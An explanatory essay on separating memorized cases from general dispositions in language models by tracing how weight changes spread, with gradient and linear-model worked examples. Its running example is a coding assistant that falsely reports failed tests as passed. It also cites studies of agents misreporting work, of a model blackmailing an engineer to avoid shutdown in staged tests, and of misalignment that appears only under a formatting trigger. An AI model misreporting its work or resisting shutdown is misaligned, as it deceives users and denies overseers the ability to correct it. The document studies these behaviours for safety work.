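# Telling memorized behaviors from general dispositions by how changes to a language model spread

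## What is being asked, and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from examples, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so the cause of a particular behavior is hard to identify. The model may be reproducing specific examples it stored during training, or it may have learned a general rule that also covers cases unlike any of those examples. The two can look the same from the outside. One proposed test is to change the model slightly and see what else about its behavior changes.

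Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, a language model that can edit files and run commands for a developer. On a billing project, the assistant runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code works. Three of the forty tests fail, but the assistant reports in its closing message that all forty passed. The company's engineers take a few hundred sessions from the billing project, correct the closing messages to match the test results, and train the model further on the corrected sessions. The assistant stops making false reports on the billing project. The engineers then try it on a mobile game, a weather site and a program in another programming language. Either it still reports failed tests as passed on those projects, or it has stopped doing so there too.

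This case differs from an honest mistake because the failures were in the assistant's own log. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, makes the same distinction. An agent that saw only passing tests and reported them accurately has made an ordinary coding error, even if hidden tests fail later.

Real assistants do something like this, though the exact behavior is rarer than similar ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 235 overstated what the work had achieved and only 21 misreported the outcome of a check. In one of those 21, the agent had filtered a code checker's output down to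 a summary line and announced "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent, and found misreported work in about 23%. That share grew over time, while the overall rate of pushback episodes fell.

Staged tests give a milder picture. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers fourteen coding-agent configurations on small repositories that each offered a tempting shortcut. In twelve runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Such counts show how often false reports occur, but not whether the reports come from stored cases or from a general rule.

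### Why the difference matters for safety

The company's most immediate question is whether its patch is enough. If one general rule produced the false reports and the correction changed that rule, a few hundred billing sessions were enough to fix the reports in every other project too. If the correction changed only how the assistant reports on the billing project, the engineers still have to find all the other places where it misreports, and they will probably hear about most of them from users.

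Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into a version of this problem when it tried to stop Claude from acting unethically in staged scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes these attempts. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down a very similar temptation reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, and Kutasov and colleagues judged that it was "likely to narrowly fix the symptom". They also trained on a dataset about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest one, in which a *user* faces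 an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. This worked as well on the staged scenarios and better on a broader assessment.

Test results raise the same worry. If the company's testers try the corrected assistant on fifty new projects and see no false report, how reassuring that is depends on whether those projects would have triggered the behavior if it were still there. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a case where a clean result would have misled testers. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat (80%) and code with security holes that the assistant never mentioned (20%). On standard questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, which makes a prompt look a little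 like the insecure-code examples.

Developers also have to predict how a model will behave, well or badly, in situations nobody tests, based on some idea of what it has learned. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes the fragility of safety training to models learning a brittle behavior that later training easily overwrites, instead of a robust policy. Yet *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single example of a refusal can restore safe behavior in models that researchers had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Attack success rates differed by only one or two percentage points depending on which model had written the refusal. Safe behavior can therefore be both easy to remove and quick to restore, and either result alone would give a one-sided picture of how firmly established it is.

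### Weights, loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field in *Nature*, compared the weights to knobs that define how the machine turns inputs into outputs. A typical system of that time had hundreds of millions of weights, and large language models now have many billions. Training sets their values automatically.

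A training example, for a language model, is a stretch of text. Given the beginning, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is a number for how badly it did. The usual choice is

$$L = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. In one of the corrected billing sessions, the log shows three failures and the next word of the closing message is "failed". If the model gave "failed" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that word is about 2.3. If it gave 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

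To bring the loss down, the training program needs to know which way to turn each knob. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The program then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient entry for the weight $w$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Take a weight of 0.50 with a gradient entry of 2.0 and a step size of 0.01. The new weight is 0.48, and this one adjustment should lower the loss by roughly 0.04. Real training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights at once and repeats the procedure a huge number of times, usually with refinements to the basic step.

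Developers do this in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns a broad base of information. Fine-tuning then trains the pre-trained weights further on a smaller dataset that developers have chosen for a purpose, such as better performance in one field. Some later training rewards or penalizes the model's own outputs instead of giving it texts to imitate, but it also changes the weights. The company's correction in the invented example is fine-tuning on a few hundred sessions.

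Nothing in those sessions concerns the mobile game, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the corrected billing reports. But the assistant uses the same weights for every project, so a step that improves the billing reports may also change the reports on the game, or may leave them much as they were. The loss on the billing sessions can be low in either case.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe this gap as the difference between training and learning. Training lowers the loss on a finite set of examples, while learning lowers the expected loss on the whole range of data from which those examples came. Training can succeed where learning fails. For example, a network can fit a picture of a cat mislabeled "chair", though it would never give the picture that label without having trained on it.

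### Perturbing a model and reading the spread

A perturbation, as the word is used here, is a deliberate change to a model's weights or training data, made to see what else changes. The spread is the pattern of changes on inputs that the perturbation did not target. Researchers perturb language models in four main ways:

- They add training data, usually by fine-tuning on examples of a behavior or of its correction, and then test the model on prompts unlike those examples.
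- They estimate influence, which means calculating, without retraining the model, how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.
- They edit the model, making a small targeted change to its weights so that one fact or response comes out differently.
- They apply unlearning, which is further training or a change to the weights meant to remove either the effect of certain examples or a whole body of knowledge or behavior.

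OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives an example of how a change spreads. Researchers took a model about the size of the company's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in a difficult situation, a second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither set. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy scored best and the second worst. On most of the chat tests, the first two copies scored about alike. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. The effect spread only narrowly, though this may be partly because the copies went through a long stage of reasoning training between the documents and the tests.

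People propose to treat wide spread as a sign of a general rule and narrow spread as a sign of stored cases. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) contains an early version of this inference, based on influence. If a model answered by splicing together passages from its training data, the most influential passages for an answer should include some that express near-identical thoughts. If the influential passages shared only a theme with the answer, that would suggest higher-level concepts.

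The inference is disputed, most actively in the case of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. One reading is that the narrow training gives the model a broadly bad character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this reading in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the planned training data in the model's internal activity. Prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. (They averaged the harm scores over groups of up to twenty prompts, so single prompts are less predictable than this figure may suggest.) On this account, a behavior can appear widely without any change in the model's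 character, because many prompts resemble the training data to some degree.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about the data. Its experiments at first suggested that a few good examples could erase the harmful behavior almost at once. But when the experimenters evened out a superficial feature of the training texts without changing their meaning, the models again switched back and forth between harmful and harmless behavior as the training changed.

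*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence estimates may miss redundancy, where many training sentences teach the same thing and only removing the whole group would have a measurable effect. If fifty similar sessions had taught the coding assistant to misreport, each one alone might look unimportant.

The company in the invented example could misread either result. If the false reports stop on every project, the reason may be that test logs from different projects look much alike. If they stop only on the billing project, the assistant may still have a general rule of reporting success and have stored the correction as an exception for billing.

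## Definitions of stored case, general rule and disposition

Whether the assistant stored its correction as an exception or changed a general rule depends on what happened inside the model, and the question can be answered only if the terms have definitions that somebody could check. A stored case is a response that depends on one training example, or a few similar ones, and disappears if the developers leave those examples out. A general rule is one shared computation that produces a behavior across many inputs, including inputs unlike any in training. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whatever produces it inside the model. Stored cases have an exact mathematical measure, general rules have only competing tests, and the most developed account of dispositions comes from philosophy.

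### Training with and without an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a measure that compares models trained on an example with models trained on everything except that example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $A$ is the training procedure and $f$ is a model that $A$ produces. The example consists of an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$ in the training data. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

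Suppose the coding assistant's original training data include a session in which the log shows a failed test but the closing message is that all tests passed. The engineers train 100 models with this session and 100 without it, then give every model the same log. In the first group 90 models write the false message, as do 15 in the second. The session's score is the difference between these rates, 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Feldman suggests calling an example memorized when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5, so this session counts as memorized. For another session the figures might be 90 and 88, a score of 0.02. About 90% of the models misreport that log whether or not they trained on the session, so they must have learned to do so from other data. They may have learned a general rule, or the data may contain a near-copy of the session.

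Training 200 models per example is impractical, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores by reusing the same models for every example. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each model then serves as a "with" model for the images it trained on and a "without" model for the rest. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or higher. Leaving all of these out of training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of randomly chosen images were left out.

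Feldman explains that memorized examples help with new images because much of the data is rare, such as pictures of unusual species or from odd camera angles. If the training set contains only one picture of a rare kind, a model cannot infer its label from the other pictures and has to store it. Storing the label then helps the model with other pictures of that kind. One picture is also not enough for the training procedure to distinguish a rare kind from a labeling mistake, so it has to store both.

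Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the measure to text and gave it its usual current name, counterfactual memorization. They used the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly in place of a correct label. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Two notices about stock options, which differed in little more than the company, dates and prices, scored about 0.036 each.

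### The effect of one example on another

The same comparison works for two different examples. Triantafillou and colleagues define the *cross-influence* of example $i$ on example $j$, a term they take from earlier work on privacy, as

$$\text{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

The models still differ only in whether they trained on example $i$, but the engineers now test them on example $j$. Let $j$ be a failing log from the mobile game, with the false message as its answer. If 40 of the 100 models trained on the billing session misreport on the game, compared with 5 of the 100 trained without it, the cross-influence is 0.35, and that single session accounts for most of the misreporting on the game by the models trained on it.

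A stored case can affect a model's behavior on other inputs, mostly ones that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized ImageNet pictures that raised the chance of a correct answer on some test picture by at least 0.15. They found 1,462 such test pictures, about 3% of the test set, and for 1,298 of them only one training picture had an effect that large. The training and test pictures usually looked alike. In the news text that Zhang and colleagues studied, influence was highest between nearly identical articles and lower between different reports of the same event.

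Because of the redundancy mentioned earlier, a general rule that thousands of sessions teach can score close to zero on both measures. Triantafillou and colleagues list what can happen when a developer perfectly removes the effect of some examples. If the examples have little influence on themselves or on others, the model does not change. If they influence only themselves, the model gets worse only on them. If they also influence other examples, the model gets worse on those too. In their illustration, a dataset has many circles and few stars. After two circles and a star are removed, the model still gets the circles right, because the remaining circles teach the same thing, but it gets the star wrong.

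Near-copies produce the same low score for a different reason. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on questions and answers, and for some of these they added four variants of the answer with one token changed. They measured influence by the change in loss, so scores can exceed 1. An example's average influence on itself fell from 1.410 to 0.495 when it had near-copies. Yet the model reproduced the answers with near-copies far better, with an average text overlap of 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.070 for the unique ones. Anyone looking only at the influence score would have concluded that the model had memorized them less.

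Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training example on the answer. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique examples, but only 1.3 times for examples with near-copies. The definition of a stored case therefore has to allow for "a few close ones", and the removal must take out the whole cluster.

Stored cases also differ in why they persist. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes memorized passages that are repeated in the training data from those that are not. Training on other data constantly overwrites the repeated passages, and the model retains them only because it relearns them from each new copy. The unrepeated passages persist without being relearned because the weight changes from training on other data point, on average, in unrelated directions.

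### Two tests for a rule

Counterfactual memorization identifies isolated stored cases well, but it gives no positive evidence of a rule. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) define both kinds of reasoning. A model reasons from cases if removing similar examples from the training data badly hurts its answers to certain questions. It reasons from a rule if its answers hold up however the data is split into training and test sets, as long as the training set still contains enough to learn the rule. In their arithmetic tests, they remove a whole block of neighboring sums so that near-copies don't remain in the training data.

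Hu and colleagues concede that following a rule also takes some memory. To add 42 and 57 digit by digit, one has to know that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. They call such items "unit rules". If a model can produce 42 + 57 = 99 only because that exact sum was in its training data, then its unit rules are the cases themselves. They count a model as following a rule if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it.

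Column addition involves 100 sums of two single digits, or 200 if each is counted with and without a carry. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and ten billion from 0 to 99,999. All of these sets are finite, so the criterion depends mostly on what counts as a "reasonable size". A model that stored all 10,000 sums up to 99 + 99 would arguably meet the criterion for that range and fail it for longer numbers. Whether a model meets it therefore depends on the range of inputs considered, which is easy to state for addition and much harder to state for honesty in test reports.

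An older test comes from the psychology of how people learn categories. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) explain it with colored shapes in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. A learner is told that a green diamond is a "dax" and that a purple circle and a purple diamond are each a "fep", and must then classify a green circle. A learner that uses the simplest rule that fits the data goes by color and answers "dax". A learner that compares the new object with each remembered one, on every feature, has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its color with the dax and its shape with a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues call this *partial exposure*, since the learner has seen circles, but only purple ones. The control condition leaves out the purple circle. Both kinds of learner should then answer "dax", so the drop in accuracy from the control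 to partial exposure measures how much a learner relies on similarity to examples.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the test to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Small transformers that learned the categories in their weights through training classified entirely by the rule. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, transformers that had learned to use such examples split their answers evenly between the two labels, as a system that only compares examples would.

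A language model with 70 billion weights, trained on ordinary text, partly followed the rule even when the examples were in the prompt, while one with a billion weights hardly did so. Chan and colleagues did not test how these language models use information in their weights, because that would have required controlling the training data and retraining at large scale. The results are four years old and concern models that are now far out of date, but they still show that a model may treat the same information differently depending on whether it arrives through training or through the prompt.

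But partial exposure measures how many features a learner uses, which is only loosely related to how it stores what it knows. Someone who remembers every object separately but cares far more about color than shape will also answer "dax". And a general rule that needs two features, such as "green and angular", will look like reliance on examples. This may be part of why Chan and colleagues found pure rules in the weights of small transformers while Hu and colleagues concluded that transformers do arithmetic from cases. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the distinction between rules and examples as a continuum. They do not assume that rules are better, because a rule applied everywhere may go wrong on rare cases that really are different.

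### What a disposition is

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers describe a disposition such as fragility by a stimulus condition (being struck) and a manifestation (breaking). The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do $M$ when $C$ if and only if it would do $M$ if $C$ were the case. For the coding assistant, $C$ could be that the log shows a failed test and the session is about to end, and $M$ could be reporting success in the closing message.

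The analysis has difficulty with a glass in protective packing, which would not break if struck but which most people would still call fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition by blocking its manifestation without changing the glass. Conversely, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near somebody who hates the sound of styrofoam and would tear the dish apart on hearing it.

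Both have counterparts in software. The company could install a filter that blocks any closing message that disagrees with the log. Users would then get no false reports, though the assistant would be just as inclined to write them. Or a faulty script could remove the failures from the log before the assistant reads it, and an assistant with no tendency to misreport would report that everything had passed.

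Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. This distinction matters little for real packing, because anyone can take it off and look. Fine-tuning is different because whatever it adds goes into the same weights as everything else. Philosophers still disagree about whether an object can contain a mask for its own disposition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For engineers, the practical question is whether further training could remove such a mask.

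Dispositions also come in degrees. On one account, an object is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the relevant cases. Testers similarly report how often a model behaves badly, and both measures share a weakness: they depend on someone's choice of relevant cases. For instance, the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained would seem far safer on ordinary questions than on prompts that resembled its insecure-code examples.

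In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) want testers to map how the probability of a behavior depends on the situation and the system, instead of reporting one rate. They write this probability as $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, where $v$ is the behavior, $\pi$ the features of the situation and $\theta$ the properties of the system. The tester holds the system fixed and varies features of the situation, such as how many tests fail, whether the user will read the log, and how urgent the deadline is. Behavior that varies with the difficulty of the task reflects a capability, and behavior that varies with incentives reflects a propensity. They insist that a disposition must have some causal basis in the system, but that testers can measure it without knowing the mechanism.

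Two assistants could therefore share a disposition but have completely different internal mechanisms. One has a single computation that turns any test log into a claim of success. The other has stored ten thousand sessions with false reports and answers each new log by its resemblance to the nearest few. Both misreport on billing, on the game and on the weather site. A behavior can be both memorized and dispositional, because the first term describes how the model produces the behavior and the second describes what the model does across situations.

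Research on memory in humans and animals has met the same confusion. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, describe a person who is bitten by a German Shepherd and then grows nervous around other large dogs. The person may have merged past experiences into one general memory, or may recall separate memories when meeting a new dog and combine them then. The group came to think that both accounts are probably right, perhaps under different conditions. They warn against equating a successful generalization with a generalized representation. For neural networks, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features, so stored cases may affect more than the inputs most similar to them.

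### Hard cases

English past tenses follow a rule with exceptions. A model that adds "-ed" to unfamiliar verbs and writes "went" as the past tense of "go" has a general rule and, it seems, a stored case. But "went" occurs in a vast number of training sentences, and leaving out one of them would change nothing. If every sentence containing it were left out, the model would presumably apply the rule and write "goed". So the "few close ones" in the definition of a stored case have to be few in distinct content, however many sentences repeat that content. The exception may not be perfectly isolated either, since learning "went" probably helps the model with "underwent".

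A thousand examples that share a template are harder to classify. The stock-option notices have scores near zero, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to similar examples splitting the influence among them. The model may have learned one pattern with slots for the company and the price, or it may have stored many notices separately. Its response to a company that appears in none of them would help to decide, though a model could also respond correctly by comparing the new notice with stored ones. A single pattern would be a shared computation, and therefore a rule by the first half of the definition. Whether it meets the second half depends on how different an input must be to count as "unlike any in training", which no existing definition specifies. The reasonable course is to call it a narrow rule and state its range.

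The assistant may also be playing a part. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model can be seen as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. If training on false reports makes that character dishonest, the model might flatter users and invent sources as well as misreport tests. Philosophers would call this a multi-track disposition, one property with many pairs of stimulus and manifestation, as a fragile thing may crack when struck or when twisted. Choosing the character would be a shared computation, and so a general rule, but the particular lies could still draw on stored passages about liars. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, object that there are many such roleplay views, that people apply them inconsistently, and that it is unclear what each one predicts. The objection is fair here, because almost any spread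 will fit a character account that does not specify which behaviors should change together.

Finally, suppose the assistant misreports on every billing project, including new ones, and nowhere else. No single session matters much, and the behavior extends to logs the assistant has never seen, so within billing this looks like a general rule. Partial exposure might suggest reliance on examples, because the rule uses two features, the failed test and the billing project. The assistant could be disposed to misreport only on billing projects, or disposed to misreport everywhere, with something masking the disposition outside billing. Both descriptions fit every report it has written so far, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the weights change. If something in the weights suppresses the behavior outside billing, further training that weakens it should lead to false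 reports on the game and the weather site, even if that training contains no false reports.

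## How a change to a model reaches other inputs

When the engineers take one small training step on a billing session, a short calculation shows how much the assistant's reports on the mobile game will change too.

Let $f(x)$ be a number that the model computes from an input $x$, such as a score for how strongly it leans towards reporting success after reading the log $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast this score rises as each weight goes up. A training step on input $a$ moves the weights by

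$$\Delta w = -\eta \, L' \, \nabla f(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L'$ is the rate at which the loss on $a$ changes with the score $f(a)$. On any other input $b$, each weight changes the score by the distance it moved times its entry in $\nabla f(b)$. Adding this up over all the weights gives

$$\Delta f(b) \approx \nabla f(b) \cdot \Delta w = -\eta \, L' \, \nabla f(a) \cdot \nabla f(b).$$

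The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. A weight contributes only if both scores depend on it, and its contribution is negative if raising it would raise one score and lower the other. Putting $a$ in place of $b$ gives the change on the target itself, and dividing one by the other removes the step size and the loss:

$$\frac{\Delta f(b)}{\Delta f(a)} \approx \frac{\nabla f(a) \cdot \nabla f(b)}{\nabla f(a) \cdot \nabla f(a)}.$$

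*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio to define how similar two inputs are for a given network. If the ratio is close to 1, changing the output on $a$ changes the output on $b$ by about as much. Swapping $a$ and $b$ can change the ratio, because their gradients may differ in length. Dividing the dot product of the two gradients by both lengths gives a symmetric measure between −1 and 1, the usual form of gradient similarity.

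The result is only first-order, meaning that it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size. Over many steps the gradients can change as well, and the calculation has to start again from the new weights. (Influence functions use the same inner product with a correction for the curvature of the loss.)

For a language model, the formula needs two more factors. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses such a formula to study how training on one response affects others, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives it in full. One factor is the gap between the model's probabilities on $a$ and the correct answer, which sets how strongly training on $a$ changes the model. The other accounts for the constraint that the probabilities on $b$ must add up to one. If the assistant already gives the honest billing report a probability of 0.99,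 the gap is tiny, and more training on that report will hardly affect the game, however much the two projects have in common. A weak effect on other inputs may therefore mean only that the model had little left to learn.

Ren illustrates the formula with a network that reads handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network also gave the label "4" more probability for a picture of a 9, but its output for a picture of a 0 hardly changed.

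### Describing the spread

Four properties of the spread are worth recording separately. Its *size* is the ratio above, the change on another input as a share of the change on the target. Its *reach* is how different an input can be from the target and still have its output change. Its *direction* is whether that output moves the same way as the target's or the opposite way. Its *selectivity* is how much more the change affects related inputs than unrelated ones. For example, the company's correction has a long reach if it stops false reports on every project, but poor selectivity if it also makes the assistant report failures when every test has passed.

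Selectivity depends on what "related" means. "All forty tests passed" and "Not all forty tests passed" share almost every word but contradict each other. "The suite ran clean" means the same as the first sentence but shares hardly any words with it. "The release can go ahead" may follow from the first sentence under the company's rules, though its wording and meaning are different. An engineer usually wants a correction to follow meaning and consequence, but the gradients depend on whatever the network's computations for different inputs have in common. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found very similar gradients for a fact and its negation, and a similarity near zero for the same fact in English and Chinese. Both results suggest that shared words mattered more than meaning in the models tested, which are now old.

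### A linear model with numbers

The simplest model that shows all this is

$$f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is a fixed list of features of the input and $w$ is a list of weights, one per feature. The gradient of $f(x)$ is just $\varphi(x)$, so the spread depends on which features two inputs share.

Suppose each log has its own feature, equal to 1 for that log and 0 for every other. This is a one-hot representation, and it makes the model a lookup table. The inner product of any two logs' feature vectors is 0, so correcting the score on one log doesn't change the score on any other. If the model instead has a single feature that equals 1 for every log, any change to the score on one log changes the scores on all the others by the same amount.

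Most cases lie in between. Let each log have a shared feature of 0.6 and a private feature of 0.8:

$$\varphi(a) = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \qquad \varphi(b) = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8).$$

To raise the score on $a$ by 1, a training step adds 0.6 to the shared weight and 0.8 to $a$'s private weight. The score on $a$ rises by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The score on $b$ rises by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because only the shared weight affects it. The spread is 36% of the targeted change.

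It grows if the engineers train on more logs. If they use $n$ logs, each with its own private feature, and train until all $n$ scores have changed by 1, the score on a new log changes by

$$\frac{0.36\,n}{0.36\,n + 0.64}.$$

That is 36% for one log, 85% for ten and over 99% for 300. Every log pushes the shared weight in the same direction, while only one log pushes each private weight. Charpiat and colleagues found a useful form of this effect when they trained a network to align satellite photographs with building maps. Their training examples were badly misaligned, but the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5 over three rounds of training and realignment, because the errors in similar examples largely averaged out.

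Suppose instead that the 0.8 belongs to a feature that all billing logs share and the game lacks. Every billing log then pushes the weights in the same direction, and the game gets 36% of the change whether the engineers train on one session or 300. So the same model can show narrow or wide spread, depending on how varied the training data are.

### Different storage, same spread

Take two linear models with these features, both of which misreport on $a$ and $b$ with a score of 1. The *shared model* does it with a shared weight of 1.67 and private weights of zero. The *private model* has a shared weight of zero and a private weight of 1.25 for each log. In the terms used so far, one follows a small general rule and the other has two stored cases. The engineers now try three changes on a fresh copy of each model:

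| Change | Shared model: scores on $a$ and $b$ | Private model: scores on $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Train until the score on $a$ is 0 | 0 and 0.64 | 0 and 0.64 |
| Delete the shared weight | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Delete $a$'s private weight | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Retraining gives the same result in both models. The gradient is $\varphi(x)$, which doesn't contain $w$, so the current weights don't affect where the change goes. Even a behavior stored entirely in private features spreads by 36% when the engineers retrain it.

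The private arrangement is plausible. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and trains on 300 logs, with a target score of 1 for the log with the false report and 0 for the 299 honest logs. Once the model fits them all, training on the honest logs has kept the shared weight close to zero. The model gives a new log a score of about 0.003, so the false report is an isolated exception. But one more step that raises the score on the false-report log by 1 would raise the score on every other log by 0.36.

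An insertion test, which adds a behavior and measures where else it appears, therefore measures how a linear model *learns*. It doesn't show where an existing behavior is stored. Among removal tests, deleting weights separates the two models immediately, but training a behavior out has the same weakness as training it in, because only the sign of the step changes. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models that unlearn by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten. Each step also moves the weights along the gradients of related facts, in proportion to their similarity.

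### Redundancy

Deleting components one at a time can miss those that are each enough to produce a behavior. Suppose two components each add 1 to the assistant's score for a false report, and the assistant writes the report whenever the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 2 with both in place and 1 if the engineers delete either, so every false report remains. They would conclude that neither component matters, though deleting both would end the behavior. Searching for such groups can require many tests, because twenty candidate components form 190 pairs and about a million combinations of all sizes.

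Measuring the score instead of counting false reports would help here, because the first deletion lowers the score from 2 to 1. It wouldn't help if the network used the larger of the two contributions instead of their sum, because the score would then be 1 both before and after the deletion.

Redundant training data have the same effect. In the calculation with 300 logs, retraining without one log lowers the score on that log only from 1 to 0.994 and hardly changes the score on a new log.

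Wang and colleagues tested something close to this in a language model. They invented 12 people with ten attributes each and wrote two questions and answers per attribute, one that stated it directly and one that only implied it. For example, a patient who needs regular insulin probably has diabetes. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-weight model, on both sets and then made it unlearn only the direct answers. The model retained more of the direct answers than a copy that had never been trained on the indirect ones. Making the model unlearn both sets worked better.

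Wang and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructed the missing facts by reasoning from the related ones. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if training on the related answers had instead strengthened the same stored facts. Either way, the effect of removing one set depended on what else the model had learned, so a removal that changes little does not prove that the removed set had no influence.

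### Networks that learn their features

In a deep network, early layers compute the features that later layers use, and training changes both. The gradient therefore depends on the current weights, so how a network stores a behavior can affect how a change spreads to other inputs.

Add a layer to the toy model. Two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each compute a weighted sum of the same features as before, and the output is $f = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$. The inner product of the gradients becomes

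$$(v_1^2 + v_2^2)\,\varphi(a)\cdot\varphi(b) + h_1(a)\,h_1(b) + h_2(a)\,h_2(b).$$

The last two terms are new, and they are large when the same unit is active on both inputs. In a *shared network*, one unit reads the shared feature and outputs 1 on both logs, with $v_1 = 1$, and the other unit has only zero weights. In a *private network*, one unit outputs 1 on $a$ and 0 on $b$, the other does the reverse, and $v_1 = v_2 = 1$. Both networks score 1 on both logs, but retraining now distinguishes them. A step on $a$ spreads to $b$ by 1.36/2, or 68%, in the shared network and by 0.72/3, or 24%, in the private one.

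How well it does so depends on details that no report would reveal. If we make the hidden activations ten times smaller and the weights $v$ ten times larger, both networks behave exactly as before, but the spread is about 36% in each. The first term is then much larger than the others, and the networks respond to training almost like linear models with fixed features.

Charpiat and colleagues derive the general version. In a plain network, the inner product adds up the activations that two inputs have in common, each weighted by its effect on the output. They also prove that if two inputs have identical gradients, every activation that matters to the output is the same for both. Identical gradients would therefore be strong evidence of a shared computation, but the proof does not cover networks that use the same weights in several places, as transformers do at every position in a text.

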